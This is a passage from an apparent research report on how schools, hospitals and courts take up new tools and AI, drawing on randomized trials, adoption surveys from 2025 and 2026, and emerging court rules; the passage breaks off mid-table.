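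The effect of remote hearings on court decisions is mostly unknown. Ingrid Eagly's 2015 study of immigration courts suggests looking beyond judges' rulings. Detained immigrants who appeared by video were more likely to be deported than those who appeared in person, although judges did not reject their claims more often. Those on video were less likely to find a lawyer or make a claim at all. A survey of judges would miss such an effect, just as judges in Cook County could not see that television was raising bail. Dutch schools found their learning losses within weeks because they already tested every pupil twice a year, and courts have no equivalent test.

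## Randomized trials of tools and of the barriers to them

Researchers have run many more randomized trials of new tools in schools than in courts, partly because schools already test their pupils. In a randomized trial, a lottery decides who gets the tool. The groups with and without it are alike on average at the start, so a large difference afterwards almost certainly comes from the tool.

Most trials compare everyone who got the offer with everyone who did not, including people who accepted the tool and ignored it. If the offer matters only to people who use the tool, then

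average effect = share who use it × average gain among users

A result near zero can mean that hardly anyone used the tool or that it did not help those who used it. Researchers can tell which only if they also record use.

### Laptops in Peru

One Laptop per Child, a charity that grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, designed a cheap laptop called the XO and sold it to governments. Its founder, Nicholas Negroponte, shared Seymour Papert's belief that children learn a great deal by exploring a computer for themselves. Peru, the largest buyer, chose by lottery which of several hundred rural primary schools would get the laptops first.

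Cristia, Ibarraran and colleagues (2017), in *Technology and Child Development*, compared 318 of these schools after 15 months. The program had raised computers per pupil from 0.12 to 1.18, and pupils used computers much more at school and at home. Their mathematics and language scores did not improve.

*The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2026) used data on 531 schools up to 2019 to test whether 15 months had been too short for teachers to work out what to do with the laptops, as the productivity J-curve could suggest. It ruled out an average gain of more than 0.05 standard deviations on the national second-grade exams, about enough to move a pupil from the 50th to the 52nd percentile. The laptops had no detectable effect on whether pupils finished secondary school or went to university. The share of pupils who moved up a grade each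 year fell by one percentage point.

The government later gave some laptops to the comparison schools too, which would make any benefit look smaller. But the results were the same for the early years, when the difference in access was largest.

A survey of 140 schools in 2013 helps explain the failure. Teachers were supposed to get 40 hours of training, and those in the laptop schools were 35 percentage points more likely to have had some. Yet they were no better at using computers than other teachers, and computer use in their classrooms was only slightly higher. Pupils used the laptops more at home. They became good at using the XO, a little better at using ordinary computers and no better at using the internet.

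Peru therefore paid for training to complement the machines, and the training failed. The trial cannot show what good training would have done, but it does show that schools with the machines did not develop useful ways of teaching with them on their own, even over ten years.

### Mindspark in India

Mindspark is a program that gives each pupil a diagnostic test, sets exercises at the level the pupil has reached, keeps adjusting the difficulty, and explains common mistakes. Matching exercises to each pupil's level matters in India, where Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian (2016) found in *Disrupting Education?* that the average sixth-grader in their Delhi sample was two and a half years behind the mathematics curriculum, and the average ninth-grader four and a half years behind.

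A trial of the Mindspark software recruited 619 pupils from government schools and gave about half of them, by lottery, a voucher for free sessions at a Mindspark center. The sessions ran six days a week for 90 minutes, half on the software and half in a small group with an assistant. Voucher winners attended 58 percent of sessions on average. After four and a half months they were 0.36 standard deviations ahead of the other pupils in mathematics and 0.22 ahead in Hindi. The mathematics gain would take a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 64th.

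The pupils had volunteered, and they got up to nine extra hours of instruction a week, partly from human assistants. The assistants mostly helped with homework, but the trial could not separate the effect of the software from the effects of the assistants and the extra time.

A second trial removed most of these advantages. *Adapting for scale* (Muralidharan and Singh, 2025) compared 40 government schools in Rajasthan that used Mindspark, with about 6,500 pupils, with 40 other schools. The software now replaced a quarter to a half of the weekly lessons in mathematics and Hindi. Each school that used it got a computer lab and a modestly paid local attendant to keep it running. Pupils shared computers when there were too few.

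After 18 months the Mindspark pupils were 0.22 standard deviations ahead of the other pupils in mathematics and 0.20 ahead in Hindi. These gains equaled about half of what the other pupils had learned over the same period in mathematics, and two thirds in Hindi. Most earlier attempts to replace lessons with computers had either not improved learning or set pupils back, and pupils in the 1950s had learned no more from televised lessons than from ordinary ones. Unlike television, Mindspark gave each pupil a different lesson. It also had a fixed place in the timetable and somebody to look after the machines, which Peru's laptops did not.

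The attendant was important. In the third year, one attendant covered three or four schools to save money. Pupils then spent less time on the software and gained less, though they gained as much per hour of use as before. This comparison was not based on the lottery, so it is weaker evidence than the rest. J-PAL's *Scaling Personalized Adaptive Learning (PAL) for Math and Language in India* adds that use recovered once the organizers noticed the drop and worked with the schools.

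Together, the Peru and Rajasthan trials are good evidence for missing complements and against the idea that schools cannot absorb computers. The Rajasthan teachers gave up some of their class time, covered the textbook faster and did not object to continuing. Two trials in Pakistan by Sabrin Beg and colleagues (2022) support the same conclusion. Short videos that teachers used in their own lessons raised scores by 0.3 standard deviations in four months, while similar videos given directly to pupils on tablets lowered scores by 0.4.

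Despite this evidence, few of India's roughly one million government schools use Mindspark. J-PAL counted just over 2,200 in 2024–25, about nine years after the first trial. One reason may be that it did not improve pupils' marks in school exams in either Delhi or Rajasthan. The exams test eighth-grade material, and the average eighth-grader in Rajasthan was working at a fourth-grade level, so a pupil who advanced from third-grade to fourth-grade arithmetic would still fail. A head teacher who judges the program by exam results would see no reason to keep it.

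Other Indian states are trying similar software. EducationWorld reports that in a trial in Andhra Pradesh led by the economist Michael Kremer, pupils who used a rival program learned about 2.3 times as much as those who did not. Such multiples look large partly because pupils in the comparison schools learn so little.

### AI tutors

Mindspark chooses among exercises that people wrote in advance. A tutor based on a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, can also discuss a pupil's own attempt. Four trials that appeared in 2025 tested such tutors. Greg Kestin and colleagues ran one with physics students at Harvard, Martín De Simone and colleagues at the World Bank ran one with secondary pupils in Nigeria, and Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran one at a high school in Turkey. Google and the education company Eedi ran the fourth in British schools.

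| Trial | Sample | How pupils used the AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kestin and colleagues | 194 university students | One lesson with the AI at home, another in a well-taught class | More than twice the learning gain, in less time |
| De Simone and colleagues | Several hundred pupils | After-school sessions with a teacher present, for six weeks | English scores 0.23 standard deviations higher |
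| Bastani and colleagues | Nearly 1,000 pupils | Four 90-minute practice sessions in class | Plain chatbot: 17 percent lower marks in a later exam without AI. Tutor that gave hints: no change |
| Google and Eedi | 165 pupils | Chat during online mathematics work, with a human tutor checking each message | 66 percent solved the first problem on the next topic, against 61 percent with a human tutor alone |

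The Turkish trial is the most useful warning against judging AI tools by the work pupils finish with them. Pupils with the plain chatbot solved 48 percent more practice problems than pupils without AI, and those with the hint-giving tutor solved 127 percent more. Once the AI was taken away, neither group did better than the pupils who had never had it. Many pupils had asked the plain chatbot for answers.

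The good results also depended on preparation. Kestin's team wrote step-by-step solutions into the AI's instructions so it would not make up its own, and Bastani's hint-giving tutor relied on teachers' notes about common errors. This preparation is small-scale co-invention, and newer models probably need less of it. All four trials used models well behind the best of late 2026.

The four trials measure how much pupils gain from using an AI tutor, but they provide little evidence of how many would use one voluntarily, because the sessions were part of a course, a class or a supervised program. The share who use a tool can be tiny. In a 2024 article called *The 5 Percent Problem*, the education writer Laurence Holt pointed out that the gains reported for several mathematics programs came from the roughly 5 percent of pupils who used them as much as their makers recommended. If a program raises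 scores by 0.3 standard deviations among 5 percent of pupils and does nothing for the rest, the average gain is 0.015 standard deviations, which is too small for a school to notice.

Cost is a stronger argument for AI tutors than these scores are. Richard Clark argued that schools should buy the cheapest medium that teaches equally well. Muralidharan and Singh cite an American trial by Bhatt and colleagues in which pupils who divided their time between a human tutor and a computer program gained about as much as pupils in an earlier version with only human tutors, at 30 percent lower cost.

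### AI that drafts doctors' notes

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. Two randomized trials of these scribes appeared in the journal *NEJM AI* in late 2025. In one, Paul Lukac and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, assigned 238 doctors in 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX, a rival scribe called Nabla, or no scribe. Over two months, doctors with Nabla cut the time they spent on each note by 9.5 percent more than doctors without a scribe. The difference with DAX was under 2 percent and could have been due to chance.

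The doctors used the scribes in about a third of their visits, DAX in 34 percent and Nabla in 30 percent. If Nabla's 9.5 percent average saving came only from the notes it drafted, it cut the work on those notes by roughly 32 percent (9.5/0.30). Using it for every visit might save less, because doctors presumably chose the visits where it helped most. If anything, they used DAX more, though it saved less time. Two months may be too short for doctors to notice a difference of well under a minute per note.

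At the University of Wisconsin, Majid Afshar and colleagues gave Abridge's AI scribe to 66 doctors and other clinicians, who started at different, randomly chosen times over 24 weeks. With the scribe, clinicians spent about half an hour less a day on documentation and reported less exhaustion. The trial was small, and the clinicians knew when they were using the scribe, so some of the drop in reported exhaustion may reflect enthusiasm for something new.

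Scribes are now common in large American health systems, much more so than such modest savings would suggest. They meet nearly all the conditions under which the earlier tools spread: the doctor who uses the scribe gets the benefit, conducts the consultation as before, and can correct the draft. Neither trial showed that doctors saw more patients or that care improved, so scribes relieve doctors but only slightly change what a hospital produces.

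### Footballs in Sialkot

A tool can also work well and go unused. *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* (2017), by David Atkin and colleagues, describes the clearest experiment on why this happens. It took place among the football makers of Sialkot, Pakistan, who produce a large share of the world's footballs.

A standard football has 20 hexagons and 12 pentagons. Workers stamp them out of sheets of artificial leather with a metal die, and the pentagons leave a lot of waste. Atkin's team designed a die that packed the pentagons more tightly and got about 270 from a sheet that had yielded about 250. This lowered the cost of a ball by roughly 1 percent, in an industry where profits were about 8 percent of costs. A die cost around $300, and most firms could expect to earn that back within months.

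The researchers gave the die to 35 firms chosen at random. Fifteen months later, only about half a dozen firms in the whole cluster were using it. The usual reasons for slow adoption didn't seem to apply, since the tool was cheap, legal and simple, it fitted the existing machines, and the owners wanted to make money.

The explanation lay in how owners paid the cutters. Most cutters earned a fixed sum per piece, and the new die slowed them down while they learned to use it. A cutter who produced 10 percent fewer pieces lost 10 percent of the day's pay, while the owner kept the savings on leather. Owners relied on their cutters' opinion of the die, and the cutters told them it did not work well. One large firm that adopted the die early paid its cutters a monthly salary.

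Atkin's team then ran a second lottery among 31 of the firms. In about half of them, the team offered one cutter and one printer a one-time payment of roughly a month's earnings if they could show the owner that they knew how to use the die. Five of these firms adopted it, and none of the others did.

The numbers are small, and the demonstration may have persuaded some owners. But a payment of less than $300 a firm achieved what fifteen months of free access had not. Organizational inertia in these workshops came from a conflict of interest rather than an inability to change. One group of workers would have lost money by the change, and the owners neither knew this nor thought of compensating them.

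A better die would not have spread by itself unless it also made the cutters faster. The same problem arises wherever one person does the extra work and another gets the benefit. Doctors typed so that hospitals could bill, and Ohio lawyers paid for videotapes that saved the judge's time. A small payment, or a reduction in other duties, might have helped in some of these cases. It would help less in schools, where teachers risk losing control of a class.

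### Lawyers and judges who ignored a prediction

*Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms* (Abrams, Collopy and colleagues, 2026) reports the one comparable experiment in courts. Public defenders, the lawyers whom the state provides for people too poor to hire one, got software that predicted a client's likely sentence. This could help them advise clients on whether to accept a plea bargain. The lawyers had expressed strong interest beforehand, and in a quiz the software predicted sentences more accurately than they did.

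The lawyers used the program so little that the researchers could not measure whether it affected sentences. Interviews suggested several reasons. Lawyers were reluctant to add a step to a crowded working day for an uncertain benefit. Some distrusted a program that lacked facts they knew about the case, even though it still predicted better than they did. Ethical questions about the program's design also put some of them off.

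A defense lawyer had raised a similar objection in Simple Justice's *Would You Be A Tool To Validate A Tool?* (2016), arguing that lawyers cannot gamble with their clients' lives to find out whether a tool works. The post attacked an email in which Abrams had asked for a public defenders' office to test prediction software, apparently an early stage of the same project. This is a serious point about duty, but it assumes that the lawyer's own guess is the safe choice, and the quiz suggests otherwise.

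The experiment resembles the football one, except that Atkin's team knew how much the die saved, while nobody has shown that a better forecast gets a defendant a shorter sentence. The lawyer still has to bargain with the same prosecutor. The lawyers may therefore have neglected the software out of inertia, or because they reasonably judged that more accurate forecasts wouldn't help. Regulation is a poor explanation, since they were free to use the software.

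Judges in Pennsylvania also largely ignored a tool the state introduced in 2020 to estimate a defendant's risk of committing another crime. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), which draws on 23 interviews, attributes this more to how the courts introduced and organized the tool than to distrust of algorithms.

In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose the cases in which a judge received a risk score before deciding on a defendant's release. Early data in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) showed little overall effect on the judge's decisions. The score's recommendations also appeared harsher than necessary, unless the county gave great weight to preventing missed court dates and new crimes. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues later found from the same trial that following the algorithm alone would have led to worse decisions than the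 judge's, so the judge was probably right to take little notice of it.

Hospitals have the same difficulty with tools whose benefit users can't see. Duke's Fuqua School of Business' *When Tech Tools Get Adopted or Ignored at Work* describes a program that predicted which patients would soon return to the hospital. Pressure from regulators got staff to start using it, but use then declined. Nurses can't see the readmissions they prevent. The study was observational, but it suggests why ordering people to adopt a tool can produce use that doesn't last, as happened with television in American Samoa.

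A more accurate predictor probably would not have changed the lawyers' minds, because accuracy was already the tool's strength. A tool that did some of their work might have. In interviews for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), people who work in public defense described cost, office norms, confidentiality and the quality of the tools as barriers to AI. Better models will improve the quality and perhaps lower the cost, but they won't determine whether a lawyer may upload a client's file.

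### From willing sites to whole systems

Trials usually take place where people have agreed to them, and the results tend to shrink elsewhere. Mindspark raised mathematics scores by 0.36 standard deviations in four and a half months among Delhi volunteers, and by 0.22 in 18 months across ordinary Rajasthan schools. Part of the drop arose because only the Delhi pupils got extra hours, and the school version produced twice as much learning per dollar. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos found a similar drop across trials of reminders and redesigned letters, which raised response rates by 8.7 percentage points in academic studies and by 1.4 in larger trials that government units ran.

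Trials are also slow compared with AI development. The Andhra Pradesh trials began in July 2023 and run until March 2027, according to the AEA RCT Registry's *Scaling the personalized adaptive learning program in Andhra Pradesh, India*. A disappointing result from a 2023 model is a poor guide to a 2026 model if the model was the problem, but it still applies if the problem was the timetable, the attendant or the way owners pay cutters. This is a good reason to trust trials of barriers for longer than trials of tools.

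A lottery among individuals also cannot show what a firm would do if everyone had the tool. Eleanor Dillon and colleagues (2025) gave Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant for office software, to randomly chosen workers among more than 7,000 at 66 firms. Those who used it spent about two hours less a week on email. The researchers found no change in the mix of tasks that people did. A worker can answer email differently without asking anyone, but can't drop a weekly meeting or hand a task to another department while colleagues carry on as before. Giving the tool to scattered individuals therefore almost guarantees that the organization stays the same.

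Trials that assign whole schools avoid this problem only for the things a school controls. Rajasthan's Mindspark schools could rearrange their own week, but the state still set the textbooks and exams, and the pupils who had learned more did no better on those exams.

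## AI in schools, hospitals and courts in 2025 and 2026

Trials usually cover a few dozen schools or clinics that agreed to take part, and researchers mostly rely on surveys to study whole countries. Surveys from 2025 and 2026 show that many teachers, doctors and judges began using AI before their employers had decided what to do about it, which never happened with film or television.

### Teachers and pupils

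In 2023 and 2024 about a third of American teachers told the EdWeek Research Center that they used AI in their work. The share reached 61 percent in 2025, according to *More Teachers Are Using AI in Their Classrooms. Here’s Why* (Langreo, 2026). *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* (Langreo, 2026) reported in November 2026 that educators' use had held steady for a year.

Gallup found that 60 percent of teachers used AI for their work in the 2024–25 school year, and 32 percent used it at least weekly (Ash, *Three in 10 Teachers Use AI Weekly, Saving Six Weeks a Year*). Its latest figure is 59 percent of educators (Brenan 2026, *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most*). AI models improved a great deal between the surveys, so their quality is probably not why the other 40 percent don't use them.

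*How are Illinois Teachers Using AI?*, a statewide survey by the University of Illinois, suggests why some teachers do not use AI in the classroom. Thirty-two percent never used it, and 44 percent of those believed that it had no place in education. Others lacked the skills or felt overwhelmed by new technology. Only a small share lacked equipment or worked in a school that forbade AI. In 1941, by contrast, half of Ohio's principals blamed a lack of radio equipment for the limited use of radio in their schools.

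The share of students using AI for homework has kept rising, from 48 percent in May 2025 to 62 percent that December, according to a RAND survey reported by the trade publication MeriTalk SLG. Two thirds of the students also said that using AI more for schoolwork harms critical thinking. Access through schools is growing too. In early 2026, 49 percent of American pupils aged 14 to 18 told Gallup they could open AI tools on school computers, up from 36 percent a year earlier, Education Week reports. RAND's sample includes college students, so the comparison is rough, but more students seem to use AI for homework than can reach it through their school. Diliberti (2026), in *Higher-Income Parents Use AI More*, found that richer parents use AI more and encourage their teenagers to do the same.

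Schools were using AI before they had rules for it. RAND found that 18 percent of principals reported any guidance on AI in 2023–24, and the figure was 45 percent in spring 2025, according to eSchool News' *AI use is on the rise, but is guidance keeping pace?* (2026). Training has also grown, though much of it is limited. According to Heubeck's *More Schools Are Providing AI Training for Teachers. Is It Any Good?* (2026), the share of teachers who had received no training fell from almost 60 percent in October 2024 to 42 percent by early 2026. Only 9 percent had continuing training. Richer districts started earlier. Education Week reports that 67 percent of low-poverty districts had trained teachers to use AI by autumn 2024, compared with 39 percent of high-poverty ones.

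More training may not reach reluctant teachers. In a survey by Heubeck's colleagues, 13 percent of teachers were not at all eager to learn about using AI in their teaching, and another 24 percent were only slightly eager. Anthony Salutari, a Connecticut principal, told Heubeck that his school had found it easier to teach AI as an efficiency tool than to bring it into lessons.

Teachers' use of AI fits that remark. In 2024–25, Ash reports, 37 percent of teachers used it at least monthly to prepare lessons, 33 percent to make worksheets and 28 percent to adapt materials for particular pupils. *Teaching With AI* (2026), from the American Institutes for Research, describes one district where 94 percent of educators used AI in some way, mostly for planning, messages to parents and paperwork, and less for grading or analyzing pupils' work. Most of this happens before or after the lesson, so AI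 used this way resembles the mimeograph, which also did not change what happened in class.

Among educators who used AI, 64 percent, or about 38 percent of all educators, told Gallup that it freed time for the parts of the job that matter most to them. If they spend that time with pupils, AI could improve teaching without changing how a school works, but nobody has measured whether pupils learn more as a result. A review cited by Stanford SCALE, a university research program, found more than 800 papers on AI in education and only 20 strong causal studies. None of the 20 tested pupils' own use of AI in an American school.

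Because there is so little evidence, some researchers want schools to adopt AI slowly, as Winthrop argues in *3 reasons why ‘going slow to go fast’ is the right approach*. George Mason University's *District Leaders Navigate AI Governance and Equity on Uneven Ground* (2026) describes vendors pressing district officials to buy AI so that they don't fall behind other districts, while state and federal policies often contradict each other. Even districts that decline to buy AI cannot slow pupils' use of it on their own phones.

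### Why the surveys disagree

Estimates of how many teachers used AI in the 2024–25 school year range from 53 to 85 percent. The lowest comes from RAND, which asked English, mathematics and science teachers whether they used AI to plan or teach lessons, according to Route Fifty's *State leaders can shape responsible AI use in schools, report finds* (2025). The highest comes from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group. GovTech's *AI Use in Schools Growing, but District Policies Haven't Caught Up* (2026) adds that only about half of those teachers had received any training or information from their school.

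Companies that sell to schools report high figures too. HMH (2026), a publisher of teaching materials, says that 80 percent of educators use AI tools, up from 67 percent a year earlier, while their confidence with AI has not risen. Morning Consult's *AI Readiness in U.S. Schools* (2026), a poll that IBM paid for, found that 84 percent of respondents, who included administrators, had experience with AI tools, but it did not ask whether they used them regularly. Neither result contradicts the plateau near 60 percent, but the companies' figures alone would suggest that almost every teacher now uses AI.

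Survey answers about AI in schools also depend on who is asked. Nearly three quarters of pupils told Gallup that their school had rules about AI, but in Ash and Senseman's *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*, only 18 percent of 2,069 teachers had received formal guidance from administrators for their own work, and 34 percent had received no guidance at all. A pupil whose teacher bans ChatGPT for one essay may well report a rule, even if the school has never written one. According to Education Week, nearly eight in ten educators said that high school students in their district were getting lessons on AI, while many teenagers said they weren't.

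Time savings are the least certain, because people estimate them. Teachers in schools with an AI policy say AI saves them 2.3 hours a week, compared with 1.7 hours in other schools, according to the Walton Family Foundation, which paid for the survey. A policy may help teachers save time, or better-run schools may be more likely to write one. Nobody timed the teachers the way Sinsky's observers timed doctors.

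### Hospitals

Hospitals almost everywhere have access to AI. In an American Hospital Association survey analyzed by the federal health technology office, 71 percent of general hospitals used predictive AI connected to their electronic records in 2024, up from 66 percent in 2023. Such AI estimates things such as which patients are likely to get worse. The share was 90 percent among hospitals that bought their record systems from the leading vendor and 50 percent among the rest. HITECH had paid for the record systems, and the vendors now deliver AI through them. Use grew fastest in billing and scheduling.

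Pennic (2026), in *CCM and KLAS Research Report*, reports that 93 percent of health systems had some AI, though 63 percent lacked an advanced strategy for it. Only 44 percent had a dedicated platform for testing an outside company's tool before using it on patients, according to *Most health systems lack dedicated AI testing platforms* in Becker's Hospital Review. Epic's sepsis program shows why local testing matters. Paige Nong and colleagues found in *Health Affairs* (2025) that 61 percent of hospitals using predictive models in 2023 had checked the models' accuracy on their own patients.

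Doctors use AI about as widely. In the American Medical Association's surveys, 38 percent used it in 2023 and 66 percent in 2024. *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold* (Garewal, 2026) reports that the share reached 81 percent in 2026. The question covers everything from summarizing research papers to reading scans, so a doctor who summarizes a paper with AI once a week counts the same as one who relies on it all day.

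AI scribes have spread fastest of the tools that hospitals buy, but they save only a modest amount of time, as in the randomized trials. At the Permanente Medical Group in northern California, 7,260 doctors used them in about 2.5 million visits over 63 weeks and saved an estimated 15,791 hours of documentation. That is less than half a minute per visit, or little more than two hours per doctor over the whole period. Doctors and patients liked the scribes, and doctors spent more of the visit looking at the patient, a benefit that the time savings don't measure.

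Few hospitals can show that AI has changed their finances. Many health systems lack a developed way to attribute financial value to it, according to Deloitte research reported in *CFOs struggle to prove AI's value* (Condon, 2026). *Health systems invest billions in AI but clinical leaders aren't sold* (Dyrda, 2026) reports complaints from chief medical and nursing officers that spending had outpaced strategy. In *Healthcare struggles to scale AI past pilot stage* (Hughes, 2026), a Google Cloud executive blames unpredictable costs and growing technical complexity. Google sells products meant to solve these problems, so this is partly advertising, but the MIT Industrial Performance Center (2024) had also found few large-scale deployments two years earlier and named integration with electronic records as a major difficulty. The leading vendor's record system now helps its own AI spread, but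 it can hinder AI from other companies.

Some hospitals have begun removing AI tools. Bruce (2026), in *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying*, lists purchases that patients ignored or that Epic later made redundant by adding the same function to its records software, including a virtual guide for patients at Baptist Health and cameras for detecting falls at Renown. In *AI regrets?*, from Becker's Hospital Review, the technology chief of Reid Health in Indiana said his organization had chased interesting ideas before defining the problem. The technology chief of Nationwide Children's Hospital in Ohio said in *The AI tools that health systems retired in ‘25*, also from Becker's, that the hospital had to restart a service-desk chatbot because the option to leave it had failed. The hospital also delayed connecting ChatGPT to its files until it had finished security work on them.

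These are small, ordinary failures of co-invention, and hospitals seem to recover from them faster than from a failed records system because a chatbot is easy to switch off. But a hospital that expects its vendor to supply the same function next year has a reason to wait, as farmers waited for better tractors.

Hospitals mostly refuse AI that acts without a person checking it. In October 2026, technology leaders at Mass General Brigham, Reid Health and elsewhere still named uses they would not allow (Bruce, 2026, *The AI tools health systems still won’t deploy*). In a survey reported in Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals hesitant to adopt fully autonomous AI*, 75 percent of health leaders said they relied on people to validate what AI produced, and 12.5 percent said fully autonomous AI had been their most valuable kind. As few as eight people may have answered the survey, since all its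 percentages are multiples of 12.5.

### Radiology

In late 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that medical schools should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. By mid-2025 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorized more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, about three quarters of them for radiology. But that year American training programs offered a record number of places in diagnostic radiology, about 1,200, and the Mayo Clinic, which uses hundreds of AI models, employed 55 percent more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told *The New York Times* that year that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the reading of images.

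Deena Mousa, writing in *Works in Progress* in 2025, gave several reasons why radiologists' jobs survived. Many tools recognize a single condition on a single type of scan, and lose accuracy in hospitals unlike those that supplied the training images. Insurers and regulators have been slow to accept scans read without a doctor. Radiologists also spend only about a third of their time interpreting images, and when reading becomes faster, doctors order more scans. Newer general models considerably weaken the first reason, but they don't remove insurers' reluctance. The last two reasons concern how much work radiologists have, which a better model could increase.

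AI has saved a good deal of work in health services that already have two people read each scan, as European breast screening programs usually do. In a Swedish trial of about 105,000 women, AI sorted the mammograms so that most needed only one radiologist. Total reading fell by 44 percent, and more cancers were detected in the AI group. American radiologists normally read mammograms alone, so the software would have no second reader to replace. To replace the only reader, its makers would have to persuade regulators to accept mammograms that no radiologist has read.

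### A strong diagnostic system beside ordinary practice

Diagnosis is the clearest case of AI that can do more than hospitals use it for. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its MAI-DxO system. The system and generalist doctors worked through simulated cases, starting from a short description, then asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 percent of the time and doctors with reference materials 36 percent, according to Microsoft AI (2026) in *Building Medical Superintelligence*. In a 2025 version of the study, doctors who could not look anything up were right about 20 percent of the time.

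The system also outscored doctors, 80 percent to 47, when Microsoft tested more typical emergency cases, so its lead wasn't limited to cases that generalists seldom see and might send to a specialist. But simulated patients always have a diagnosis to find and always answer clearly, while real patients forget when the pain began, and many of them have nothing seriously wrong. A system could therefore do somewhat worse in a clinic than in these tests, though the gap is large enough that it could still outperform doctors.

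Hospitals describe more modest uses. At Mass General Brigham, one of the largest American hospital groups, AI agents run by K Health ask patients about their symptoms and suggest a possible diagnosis, and a doctor then sees the patient by video (Chief Healthcare Executive, 2026). In MedCity News' *How Mass General Brigham Decides Which AI Tools Are Worth Scaling*, the group's health information chief, Rebecca Mishuris, counted productivity tools and secure access to language models among its most useful AI. According to Digital Health Insights, Cleveland Clinic has built a scribe, a billing tool and a sepsis predictor with outside companies, and Duke Health is developing agents to draw insights from heart patients' records.

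In 2025, Penda Health and OpenAI tested an AI assistant in routine care at Penda's clinics in Nairobi. It checked clinicians' decisions in the background and warned them only when it detected a problem. Across almost 40,000 visits, clinicians with the assistant made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than those without it. Clinicians at first ignored many of the warnings, and Penda had to coach them and adjust the software before the gains appeared. Patients in the two groups reported similar recoveries, but most had minor illnesses and would have recovered anyway.

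When clinicians keep the final decision, as at Penda, AI helps only with the errors they agree to correct. Hospitals also have limited reason to want more. A correct diagnosis is only one step in treating someone, and many American hospitals earn more from additional tests and visits than from avoiding them. A doctor who follows a wrong suggestion from the AI can also expect to be sued.

### Courts

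Many judges and court employees have tried AI, usually without much guidance. UNESCO surveyed 563 judges, prosecutors, lawyers and court staff in 96 countries for a 2024 report. Forty-four percent had used AI tools such as ChatGPT for work, and 9 percent said their organization had issued guidelines or provided training. In a 2025 survey of American state courts by the Thomson Reuters Institute and the National Center for State Courts, 17 percent of respondents said their court was using generative AI, and about 70 percent said their court did not let employees use AI tools for court business.

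Federal judges appear to use AI more. Researchers at Northwestern University wrote to a random sample of 502 of them, and 112 replied. About 60 percent of those had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only about a fifth did so weekly or daily. Legal research was the most common use. Random samples are rare in this field, but judges interested in AI were presumably more likely to reply.

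Lawyers made the first public mistakes with AI. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing a brief that cited six cases ChatGPT had invented. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public list of court decisions that deal with such inventions. By November 2025 it had more than 500 entries, many involving people without lawyers. The list understates the problem because it includes only inventions that someone caught and a judge wrote about, but the count is still tiny beside the millions of documents that courts receive each year.

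In July 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew orders that contained errors such as false quotations. They told the Senate Judiciary Committee that October that an intern had used ChatGPT in one case and a law clerk had used another AI tool in the other. Judge Neals's chambers already had an unwritten rule against using AI, but such a rule does little if nobody monitors it, because clerks can use chatbots on their phones.

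In interim guidance issued at the end of July 2025, the federal courts' administrative office allowed judges and staff to experiment with AI, told them to check everything it produces, and warned against delegating core judicial work to it, such as deciding a case. Each court then writes its own policy. California's judicial council took a similar approach in 2025, requiring every court that allows generative AI to adopt a written policy by mid-December. These rules came quickly, within about three years of ChatGPT's release, whereas Canon 35 had governed cameras for four decades before Florida's experiment.

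Courts have found it harder to build tools for the public. Alaska's court system worked with the National Center for State Courts on a chatbot to guide people through settling a dead relative's estate. NBC News reported in January 2026 that the project, planned for three months, had taken more than a year. Early versions invented information, and one referred users to an Alaska law school, though the state has none. The staff could not accept an ordinary chatbot's error rate because a grieving person might act on a wrong answer, and a person had to check each answer. Better models would do more to shorten this work than to remove any of the obstacles that California's courts faced over sound recording.

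Judges must also decide when to trust machine-generated evidence. In August 2025 the federal judiciary published a proposed Rule 707 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. It would require judges to apply the reliability test for expert testimony to machine output that a party offers without an expert witness. Without the rule, a party could have an ordinary witness present the conclusions of software that nobody in court can explain. The proposal exempts simple scientific instruments. The Justice Department opposed publishing it, partly because the department thought existing rules might be enough. Under the usual timetable, the rule could not take effect before December 2027. The committee also drafted a rule on deepfakes but held it back because courts had seen few deepfakes so far.

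No court has let AI decide ordinary lawsuits, but private arbitration has moved closer to doing so. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association began offering an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties argue only in writing. The AI drafts the decision and a human arbitrator reviews it. The parties have to agree to use it, so the association needed nobody else's permission. If the service proves cheap and fair, some disputes may leave the courts, but criminal charges cannot go to arbitration, and neither can custody disputes when one parent refuses.

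### Brazil's courts

Brazil's courts adopted AI earlier than those in the United States, partly because of their backlog, which stood at about 84 million cases at the end of 2023. A single body, the National Council of Justice, sets administrative policy for nearly all of them. Brazil's Supreme Court began using a system called Victor to sort appeals in 2018. In 2020 the Council adopted rules for AI and told courts to register their systems on a shared platform, where other courts could reuse them. By 2023 the Council had counted 140 AI projects in 62 courts. New rules in 2025 allowed judges to use generative AI, including commercial products, as long as a person reviews the result and remains responsible for the decision.

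The Council set the terms and let each court build its own system, whereas England's health service bought one for everybody. Individuals in the Council's courts still use AI much as people do elsewhere. In the Council's 2024 survey, about half of the judges and staff who answered had used generative AI, most of them only occasionally.

The backlog fell by roughly 4 million cases in 2024, but AI was only one possible cause. In the same year, the Council told courts to close old tax suits over small sums, which had made up a large part of the backlog. Central direction brought AI into more courts sooner, but it is unclear how much AI sped them up.

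### What the rules stop

Most of the American rules in force stop AI from acting alone and say little about AI that helps a licensed person:

| Rule | What it stops | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
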